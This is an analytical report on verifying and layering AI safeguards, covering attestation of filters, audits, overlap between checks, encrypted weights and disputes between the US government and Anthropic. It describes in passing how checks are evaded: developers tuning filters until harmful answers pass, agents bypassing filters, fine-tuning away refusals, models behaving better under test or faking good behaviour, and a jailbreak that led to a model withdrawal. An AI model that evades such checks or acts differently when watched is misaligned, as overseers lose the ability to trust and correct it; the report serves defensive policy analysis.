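A chip can enforce a limit on operations perfectly and still fail to limit what a model can do. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Answering a PhD-level science question at 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. These are prices for running a model, so they don't directly measure how many operations training takes.

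*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training algorithms are also becoming about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched in three years with about 4.6 × 10²², which a hundred H100s running at peak speed could perform in under three days. The rate may well change, but a limit written into a chip now would have to remain useful for longer than three years.

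Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these advanced the frontier. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, which would have left most of the 2026 Claude models below it.

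Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, which gives regulators a reason to want reliable counts. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a limit on operations can slow whoever is building the most capable models. The limit can't keep a particular ability out of reach for long unless regulators lower it regularly, and each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under the rule.

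Models with the same ability can eventually run on hardware that the proposals leave out. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models able to run on a single high-end gaming card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. That estimate is more than a year old and relies on benchmarks, which may overstate how well small models do in ordinary use. It also covers only running a model. Training one still takes far more computing power than a gaming card has, but only the developer has to do that.

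## Can an outsider verify that a check is in place and running?

Customers, regulators and researchers often have to decide whether to believe a company's account of its safeguards. How much they can confirm for themselves depends on where each safeguard runs.

Published weights are the easiest to identify. Anyone who downloads a model can calculate the file's fingerprint, compare it with the one the developer published and run any tests they like. But tests cover only a sample of possible requests, and nobody can tell from the weights how the model will respond to the rest.

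Outsiders can't fingerprint a hosted model because they don't have its file. An essay from the think tank IFP points out that they can't be sure a published test result came from that model, or that nobody has changed the model since.

Outsiders learn about a provider's filters mostly from the provider's own reports and from sending requests through the service. A refusal may come from the model or from a filter, and an answer may mean that the request got past a filter or that there was no filter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that most outside assessments rely on public information and products, which rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether a developer softened or withheld bad results. Developers who grant deeper access usually do so under contracts negotiated case by case, and they can influence what the assessors examine and publish.

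Client code is on the user's device, where people can study it, as researchers did when they extracted Apple's photo-fingerprinting program. Publishing the source code makes this easier, but the app a company distributes may not match the source it published. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic about protected servers, describes reproducible builds, which would also address this problem for apps. In a reproducible build, everyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same program, so anyone can check whether the company's app matches its published source. This confirms what the company distributed, but users can still alter their own copies, so a provider or regulator can't rely on it to confirm that a check is running on a user's device.

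### Proving that a filter ran

Remote attestation could let outsiders check some of what a server runs. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) applied it to agents that developers run as online services, such as a Telegram bot. A developer may promise that every answer passes through a filter, but users can't tell if the developer has skipped or misconfigured it. The developer may also not want to publish the agent's instructions, which could be valuable.

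In this system, the developer builds an open-source filter into a public wrapper program that handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The wrapper starts in a trusted execution environment, and the hardware records the wrapper's fingerprint. The developer then loads the agent, which can stay private because the fingerprint doesn't cover it.

When a user sends a request, the agent produces an answer under the filter's control. The wrapper calculates a second fingerprint, this time of the request and the answer together, and the hardware signs a statement containing both fingerprints. The user receives this statement with the answer and checks three things:

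- The signature is valid under the hardware platform's public key.
- The program's fingerprint matches the one the user calculates from the open-source code.
- The other fingerprint matches the request the user sent and the answer they received.

If all three checks succeed, the user knows that the published program handled this particular answer and that nobody changed the answer afterwards.

Jin and colleagues built the system on Amazon Web Services with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They simulated tampering by changing a line of the filter's code 10 times, a byte of the signed statement 100 times and the answer 100 times. The user's checks detected every change. Fingerprints and signatures should reveal exactly these changes, so the result is good evidence that the team implemented both correctly. The test doesn't show whether the hardware would resist a physical attack.

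The protection slowed down the filters and the agent by 25% to 38%:

| Task | Ordinary server | Protected server | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety filter, Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 seconds | 0.55 seconds | 30% |
| Answering the messages used to test it | 2.05 seconds | 2.83 seconds | 38% |
| Fact-checking filter, Loki | 16.0 seconds | 20.4 seconds | 28% |
| Answering the questions used to test it | 1.93 seconds | 2.41 seconds | 25% |

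Producing each signed statement added about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took the user about 5. The protected server cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the agent, mainly because the filter's whole software environment had to fit in memory. That comes to about $140 a month instead of $8, which a business could easily afford but someone running a free bot might not. Neither figure includes the cost of the AI models, which outside companies ran for the experiment.

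### Proof of execution is not proof of safety

Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the test. At that rate, 46 of every 100 unsafe answers would reach users, each with valid proof that the filter had run. About four in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting proof that a filter ran as proof that an agent is safe.

A dishonest developer could make the filter perform even worse by experimenting in private with its public code until harmful answers pass. Jin and colleagues describe a financial news agent that misleads its readers while presenting genuine proof that its filter ran. Keeping the filter secret would make this harder, but users couldn't calculate its fingerprint themselves. An auditor could examine the secret filter and publish the fingerprint, although users would have to trust the auditor.

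The private agent could also undermine the proof. If it can run commands inside the protected area, it may find a way around the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add text instructions to the public program but no executable code.

In the experiment, part of the filter ran outside the protected area. The wrapper sent the text over the internet to an outside service that ran Llama Guard 3, then acted on the verdict. The signed statement could therefore show that the wrapper had asked the right service for a verdict, but not which model that service had used. Users would have to trust that service, and trust AWS to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. Running the filter model inside the protected area would remove the need to trust the outside service, but would need a more powerful machine.

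### Proving which model took a test

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses attestation to show that the model answering a user is the one that took a particular test. This addresses the doubts IFP raised about published results.

Auditors often want to keep their test questions secret so that a developer can't train a model on them, while developers want to keep their weights secret. In an attestable audit, both sides encrypt their material and send it to a trusted execution environment. The environment runs the test and releases only the overall result, with a signed statement linking the result to fingerprints of the model and the test. A public log stores the statement. When the developer offers the model to users, another trusted execution environment compares the model's fingerprint with the one in the log and runs the model only if they match. Users can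 get a signed statement with each answer, linking the answer to the model and the model's test result.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. Their protected environment couldn't use an AI chip, so the model ran on an ordinary processor and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected AI chip. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents. They expected the overhead to fall to about fivefold on AI chips that support confidential computing. That estimate now looks pessimistic because NVIDIA later measured much smaller slowdowns.

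To fit the model in memory, the team also compressed it by storing each weight with less precision. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the less compressed version on the AI chip. Under the proposed system, a developer can test a compressed copy and then offer users the full model, with proof that the copy came from it. But the proof covers only the copy's origin, and the two versions may behave differently on a safety test too.

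A statement can also be valid even if the test is far too easy. If the questions are secret, users can't judge their quality and have to rely on the auditor and regulator who agreed on them. The model might also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

The fingerprint also has to cover the right parts of the product. A fingerprint of the weights alone couldn't distinguish Claude Fable 5.1 from Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but looser filters. The test would have to include the filters to measure what a Fable user gets. Any later change to the weights would require another test. Proof-of-Guardrail is more flexible because a developer can change the agent without having the filter tested again.

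Both prototypes rely on AWS's hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several companies' hardware so that users can choose which company to trust. But every system would then hold the weights and questions, so breaking into any one could expose both. Some cryptographic proofs need no trusted hardware, but IFP considers them far too computationally demanding for AI at present.

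### Publishing the server's software

Apple already uses attestation in a consumer service. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the system it announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple promised to publish the software image for every production server and to record each image's fingerprint in a public log. Nobody can remove an entry from the log without being detected.

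Before sending a request, the user's device checks that the server is running software listed in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass this check can read it. The device does this automatically, so users don't have to verify signatures themselves, which few would do. Researchers can examine the software and earn rewards for finding serious flaws. However, Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish software after logging it, so a device may rely on a server running a version that outsiders can't inspect yet.

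Apple built the system to protect privacy. Ordinary cloud providers can promise not to keep users' data, but a software update might start recording it without outsiders being able to tell. Apple's servers have no general-purpose logging and no remote access that would let staff read requests, and researchers can check this in the published software. Apple could use the same method to show that a content filter was running, but the filter would have to work without stored conversations. The design therefore rules out the searches across sessions that other providers use to detect misuse.

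In the original system, Apple designed the chips, wrote the software and ran the data centres, so users had to trust one company for almost everything. Apple took high-resolution images of server components during manufacturing and had an outside observer monitor later hardware checks, but users can't repeat these inspections.

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run on Google's servers, using hardware from NVIDIA, Intel and Google. Apple still approves all the software. Attestation relies on at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak users' data if compromised. This precaution seems sensible because the system uses Intel's TDX, one of the technologies that the TEE.fail attack broke in 2025. Apple was still introducing the full set of protections over the summer.

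### Anthropic's confidential inference design

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes an early design for protecting model weights and customer data. A small program called a loader decrypts the data, passes it to the AI chip and encrypts the results. Most of the server's software stays outside the trusted part of the system, so engineers can change it often without putting the weights or customer data at risk. A separate keyserver releases the decryption keys only after checking the loader's attestation.

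Not all AI chips fully supported confidential computing when Anthropic published the design in 2025, so it planned to rely on cloud companies to secure their buildings and the software that separates customers sharing a machine. Its white paper with Pattern Labs adds that the cloud company must guarantee that nobody has stolen the key that the attestation depends on.

Anthropic suggested that the loader might one day require a signature from a safety classifier before running the model. The server then couldn't answer a request that had bypassed the classifier, and attestation could show outsiders that this requirement was in force. They would still need to know how often the classifier makes mistakes.

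The design's value to outsiders also depends on who controls the keyserver and who can read the loader's code. The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's system has signed after several engineers have reviewed them. If Anthropic also ran the only keyserver, it would be vouching for itself. Anthropic was exploring arrangements in which other organisations would check the code and run independent keyservers. The white paper considers making the protected program open source so that customers can inspect it, instead of sharing its code only between the developer and the cloud company.

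### What human auditors can see

People still have to judge whether a filter or test is good enough, and providers keep much of the relevant information confidential. As of July 2026, Illinois had the only US AI law requiring independent audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The governor signed it that month, and the annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

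Illinois law requires that auditors have access to all the materials they need, though they must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that auditors must have no financial conflicts of interest, and that they assess the company's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the law. An auditor could therefore learn far more about a filter than a customer can. But a company could comply with the law and still have a filter that skilled attackers can get past. The law also provides for a high-level summary of the findings, but most readers would be unable to check the evidence behind it.

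New York's original law on frontier AI also required annual audits, but lawmakers dropped the requirement when they amended the law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers must instead publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how involved outside evaluators were. A draft federal bill would go further than either state by having the government license and oversee auditing organisations. OpenAI, one of the companies that an audit requirement would affect, supports such a measure, according to CBS News' September report *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

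Other audits depend on voluntary agreements. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls, so some auditors may start before there are standards to check against.

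The public can learn little from the US government's own reviews of AI models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House would share its framework for pre-release vetting only with selected companies. If the government announced that a model had passed, outsiders wouldn't know what it had to do to pass.

The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with developers. Developers may show it confidential material, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6. But Ansari points out that the British approach assumes developers will keep taking part and doesn't settle how anyone could verify compliance if they objected.

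Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. The first is the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess a particular system. At the second, they would see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

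An accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes its model or the surrounding software. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues want continuous automated monitoring between full audits, and they want findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold. Attestation could help by revealing when a provider has replaced a filter that an auditor examined. The auditor would then have to test the new filter to find out whether it was better or worse.

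## Do checks at several layers add up?

An audit can estimate how often one check fails, but providers usually run several and expect each to catch some of what the others miss. Security engineers call this defence in depth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much a layer is worth.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a harmful request has to get past the model's trained refusal, a filter on the provider's servers and a permission rule in the user's agent software, and each check misses 10% of harmful requests. If the checks fail independently, so that getting past one makes a request no more likely to get past the next, the miss rates multiply and 0.1% of harmful requests get through all three. If half of the requests that get past one check also get past the next, 2.5% get through, 25 times as many.

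| How the failures are related | One check | Two checks | Three checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Half of what passes one check passes the next | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| All checks miss the same requests | 10% | 10% | 10% |

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) concludes from simple models that adding or improving a few defences may offset an exponential increase in the number of independent attackers. In the top row of the table, one more check would offset a tenfold increase in attackers. In the middle row, offsetting the same increase would take three or four more checks, because each one only halves what gets through.

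### How much real checks overlap

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap for checks on AI agents, using 560 proposed actions that the checks should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have passed both judges, but 5.2% did, so about half of what passed one judge also passed the other. Pairing one of the judges with a different kind of check, a set of fixed rules that matched patterns in the text, worked better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, but the pair missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

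A check's accuracy on its own poorly predicted how much it added to other checks. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but they caught nothing more when combined with any group of three judges, because the judges already caught the same actions. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the actions, yet it caught a few that groups of three judges had missed.

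The judges could also refer an action to a person. Groups of three judges that included GPT-5.5 would miss 5 of the 560 if people stopped every referred action, and 19 to 25 if people stopped none. The testers in Anthropic's approval experiment rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so the figure of 5 looks optimistic.

Nobody was attacking the checks in these tests. Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that no rule matches, and that adaptive attacks have defeated published defences of AI models. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a set from outside the area they were written for. The near-independence of rules and judges is therefore good evidence about accidents but weaker evidence about deliberate misuse.

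### Why checks miss the same things

Some requests are hard for every check. Suppose each check misses 2% of the easy half of harmful requests and 18% of the hard half, which is still 10% overall. Three checks together then let through about 0.29%, nearly three times the 0.1% in the table, even if their misses are otherwise independent.

According to the general formula in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), the share of cases that gets past two checks is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of those rates, which measures how much they rise and fall together from case to case. In this example, the product is 1% and the covariance is 0.64%, so 1.64% of cases get past both checks.

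Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models existed. Ghanem describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

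AI checks can have much more in common than those programmers did. They may share training data, a parent model, a method of safety training or the software around them. Buying the second check from another company removes only some of this overlap, since companies train on much of the same public text. Ghanem also cites findings that models favour their own output when they act as judges, and that different models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve. A model that checks another of its kind may therefore accept an answer for the same reason the other model produced it.

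It is unclear how much of the overlap comes from this kinship and how much from hard cases. Yang's estimates of the share due to hard cases ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, find a similar problem among ways of training a model to be safe. They compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Human feedback, AI feedback and supervision of a strong model by a weaker one, which all fit easily into current training practice, shared almost all their weaknesses. A model that had learned early on to fake good behaviour might get through all three. The analysis is theoretical and its ratings are judgement calls, but Yang's measurements support the same conclusion. The fixed rules alone missed slightly more harmful actions than the average judge. Yet adding the rules caught more of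 the harmful actions that groups of three judges had missed than adding a fourth judge did. Adding a different kind of check can therefore help more than adding a slightly more accurate one that resembles the existing checks.

### What an open release removes

Anyone who downloads a model can delete every check outside the weights. In the example with three independent checks, doing so leaves only the trained refusal, and the share of harmful requests that gets through rises from 0.1% to 10%. If the user then fine-tunes the refusal away, nearly everything gets through. The loss is smaller if the deleted checks mostly blocked requests the model already refused. In the middle row of the table, deleting two checks raises the share only from 2.5% to 10%.

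Tse and colleagues still see some use in shipping a separate filter with the weights, because it prevents accidents and deters unsophisticated users. A developer can also keep the outer checks in place for longer by delaying the release of the weights. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

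Developers can put more than one safeguard inside the weights, but these are exposed to the same attack. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests filtered training data together with circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce harmful content. The combination resisted some attacks better than filtering alone, including attacks on the model's internal numbers, but it improved resistance to fine-tuning only slightly, if at all.

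### Encrypted weights that run only on approved chips

A layer can protect an existing barrier instead of adding another. Encrypting a model's weights so that they run only on chips in flexHEG enclosures would protect the safeguards that come with the model. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call this controlled deployment in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*.

In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple suggest exporting chips and models together. Each chip would first prove through attestation that it was running the required software, including any filters. It would then decrypt the weights inside the enclosure and answer requests there. The user could keep those requests private but couldn't copy the weights or switch off the filters. The developer could give a foreign government permanent access to a model without letting it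 alter the model or pass it on.

Such a system has four main requirements:

- **Secret keys.** Each chip needs a private key that its owner can't extract. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers the scheme unlikely to withstand physical attacks on chips without substantial hardening.
- **A list of approved chips.** The developer has to distinguish a real chip's key from one that somebody generated on an ordinary computer. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that governments would need to trust the chip's design, oversee its production and keep a register of relevant chips.
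- **Someone to set the rules.** This could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might stop working unless they install an update every few months, so whoever approves updates could change the safeguards long after delivery.
- **No leak of the decrypted weights.** They have to stay protected on every device that runs the model, and on the developer's own machines.

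The last requirement is the hardest because an attacker needs to break only one of the devices that hold the weights, whereas they would have to get past every check in a stack. If 10,000 devices each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. The leaked copy would run on ordinary chips, and anyone could duplicate it and fine-tune away its refusals. People who wanted to misuse the model could then use that copy instead of the 9,999 devices that still enforced their rules.

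The weights could also leak from the developer. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

A different design would limit the damage from a leak on the user's side. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes splitting a model so that a monitored data centre performs a small but crucial part of every calculation, so a copy stolen from a user would be incomplete. But the model would have to connect to that data centre for every answer, and many people download models to avoid that dependence.

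None of this is close to routine use. Tse and colleagues report that nobody has demonstrated encryption and key management of this kind on a frontier-scale model, and Ansari cites a source that calls remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative". Ammann and Dalrymple estimate that a three-year programme costing about $30 million could produce a mature prototype, which industry would then have to turn into a product.

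An encrypted model of this kind would resemble a hosted model that runs on the customer's premises. It would not be open-weight, because people could adapt it only as far as the rules allowed and researchers couldn't inspect its weights. It may be enough for a hospital that wants to keep its records in the building, but not for someone who wants to study how the model works.

### The argument in "The Open-Weight Paradox"

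*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access to open-weight models may reduce safety unless people have a supervised alternative. Those who lose access may turn to unapproved tools, rely more on foreign cloud companies or switch to providers outside Western regulation, where nobody can audit what they do. The restrictions would most affect countries with little computing power of their own. The paper cites a finding that only 30 countries have public cloud regions with AI chips, and that China and the United States together have nearly as many of these regions as the rest of the world. For many other countries, a small downloaded model on an ordinary server is the most practical way to run an AI system under local control.

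The paper therefore proposes keeping models open and moving part of the control into hardware, backed by software safeguards, institutional oversight and legal liability. It suggests three starting rules for capable chips. The chips would log large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved installations so that nobody could copy them without permission, and check in periodically with an authority. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some functions but keep running.

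The evidence that restrictions push people elsewhere is plausible but indirect. In one survey the paper cites, 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that people get around their employers' bans, but it doesn't measure what would happen if governments restricted the release of weights. The paper's other main example is chip smuggling, which doesn't involve weights either.

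A more serious problem with the hardware proposal is that its logging rule applies only above a threshold, so it would miss small changes to a model. The paper criticises the EU's computing thresholds for the same gap, and points out that someone can remove a model's refusals with ten training examples for less than $0.20. The rule against unauthorised copies could protect encrypted weights, but it would conflict with letting anyone download and adapt a model.

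Hardware coverage is also weakest for the people the paper is most meant to help. They would run small models on ordinary servers, which lack the new chips, and Aarne and Petrie expect an international system could probably exempt consumer graphics chips. The paper acknowledges that older chips would go uncovered for years and compares this to the gradual phase-out of leaded petrol. That comparison is too hopeful, because old chips can run better models each year as developers learn to do more with less computing. Hardware checks may still be useful for the largest models, which need data-centre chips, but they can't replace the checks that an open release removes from small ones.

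### Layers outside the AI system

Bengio and colleagues also favour layered defence, writing that current ways of managing AI risks all have flaws but can offer much stronger protection when combined. They compare this to infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together reduce infections substantially although none works perfectly. Their description assumes that the layers are independent, which Yang's results support for some combinations and not for others. They expect layering to help less with systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, than with accidents and misuse.

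Their version of defence in depth extends beyond the model and the machine it runs on. To make a biological weapon, an attacker needs materials as well as instructions, so suppliers can control sales of certain reagents and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Someone who downloads a model can delete its filters but can't remove a supplier's screening. The screening examines a DNA sequence rather than a conversation, so it is unlikely to share many blind spots with a language model. If it caught 90% of dangerous orders, it would stop 90% of the attackers who needed to place one, even if their model no longer refused any requests. That figure is only an illustration, since Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against harms involving AI. A cyberattack may not require any purchase that a supplier could refuse, and the outer layers are then mostly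 repairing flaws beforehand and responding quickly once an attack has begun.

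## Who controls each layer, and what else can that control be used for?

Whoever can add a check to a layer can usually change or remove it, and can often use the same access for other purposes. A provider that filters out questions about nerve agents could also filter out criticism of a government, and a regulator that can switch off smuggled chips could switch off a rival country's chips.

| Layer | Who sets the check | Who can change or remove it later | What a government can do |
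| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights of a hosted model | The developer | The developer, by retraining or replacing the model | Order the developer to withdraw it |
| Weights of a downloaded model | The developer, before release | Anyone with a copy | Restrict the release or the sites that host it, but not recall copies |
| Serving layer | The developer or cloud company running the servers | The same company, at any time | Order it to filter, keep logs or suspend access |
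| Application and agent software | The app's maker, sometimes an employer | The maker, through an update; the user, by changing settings or apps | Regulate app makers and app stores |
| Operating system | The platform company, the device owner or an employer | The same parties, though some systems limit what owners can change | Require functions such as the age signal in California's AB 1043 |
| Firmware | The chip maker | The chip maker, through a signed update that someone has to install | Require functions as a condition of sale or export |
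| Chip circuits | The chip maker | Almost nobody, short of replacing the chip | Set rules before manufacture |

A cloud company can stop a customer's machines or close their account no matter what the customer is running, but it can't retrain a model unless it can read its weights. A government's power depends on where the companies are based. The United States can give orders to Anthropic and NVIDIA, while China can mainly decide whether its own companies may buy from them.

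### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

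The department threatened either to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and exclude it, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. In March 2026 the department applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what Anthropic could control in Claude Gov, the government version of Claude. The model had safeguards trained into it, and a monitor gave each prompt a risk score. But the monitor couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores or the prompts. The two remaining bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. It also couldn't "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the department had it. To change Claude, Anthropic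 had to train a replacement, which the department and cloud companies would test before use.

A department memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The government later backed away from the claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation under the first law was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

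The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the second law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority relied on the restrictions that Anthropic "encodes" into Claude before delivery, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. That dispute had left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed.

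The law defines a supply chain risk partly as a risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read these words as requiring no bad motive and considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects that this treats openly stated contract terms like sabotage. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress meant to stop deliberate subversion through deception.

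The majority has a point about the technology. A developer doesn't need a secret connection to a model to limit what a customer can do with it, because trained refusals are built into the weights. Testing before deployment would reveal many of these refusals but couldn't cover every request a soldier might make. The evidence that Anthropic would use this power against the military is much weaker. One known refusal involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the dispute over the military operation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

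Better evidence for the department's concern comes from a senior official's account of a meeting in December 2025. The official said Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. An army could reasonably refuse to depend on being able to reach a supplier by phone. It could also buy another model, as Anthropic's lawyer argued in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The designation went further by keeping Claude out of contractors' work for the department.

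The appeals ruling may not be final. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in November.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department in late February, as Anthropic's negotiations broke down. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three banned uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The first two bans closely resemble Anthropic's, but OpenAI relies much more on where the model runs.

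| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the model runs | Partners' platforms and the department's systems | OpenAI's cloud deployment only |
| Filters during use | A monitor that can't block anything | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| What the company can see | Neither prompts nor risk scores | Enough, OpenAI says, to verify that its limits hold |
| Company staff | No role in running the model | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearance |
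| Permitted uses | Everything the usage policy allows, with two firm bans | "All lawful purposes", with stated limits |

OpenAI therefore kept more technical control over a model in use than Anthropic had. A company that can change a classifier during an operation can deny service in a way Anthropic couldn't, so on the D.C. Circuit's broad reading OpenAI might also count as a supply chain risk. The department still accepted the arrangement, which suggests that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term mattered more than its technical control. When the court rejected Anthropic's free speech claim, it gave that refusal as the reason for the exclusion.

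OpenAI's limits are in places less firm than its summary of them suggests. The contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and the department can change its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract ties use to the standards in force when the parties signed it. The published text does date one directive on autonomous weapons, but that directive mainly requires testing. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only agreement rules out. That restriction would hinder a drone that loses its radio link, but would matter less for a system with a reliable connection.

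On 2 March, OpenAI and the department added clearer wording on surveillance. The new wording prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the department broke its terms. This gives a private company some power over a military that depends on its servers, and gives the public a check on surveillance that doesn't rely only on the department policing itself. Whether that is an advantage depends on how much one trusts the company and the department.

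### The June 2026 withdrawal

Three months later, the US government used a different power to stop almost everyone from using two of Anthropic's models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered people from allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the country as an export, so the order applied even though the servers were American.

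Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it couldn't readily separate users by nationality. The serving layer could block any account, but its records didn't include nationality, which the order depended on. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls for assessing users' nationality. Such controls would make a future order narrower, but they would require providers to collect more personal information and make it easier for a government to exclude particular nationalities.

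The cause was the cybersecurity jailbreak that Anthropic later blocked with a new classifier. Masnick (2026) reported on the technology site Techdirt that Amazon had alerted the government. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service. It may have acted responsibly, since a cloud company is well placed to notice a dangerous flaw.

Anthropic called the order a possible misunderstanding. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments but wanted a process set out in law, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). Such a process could require the government to state its evidence and the conditions for lifting a ban. It would also take time, a serious drawback if attackers already have a working jailbreak.

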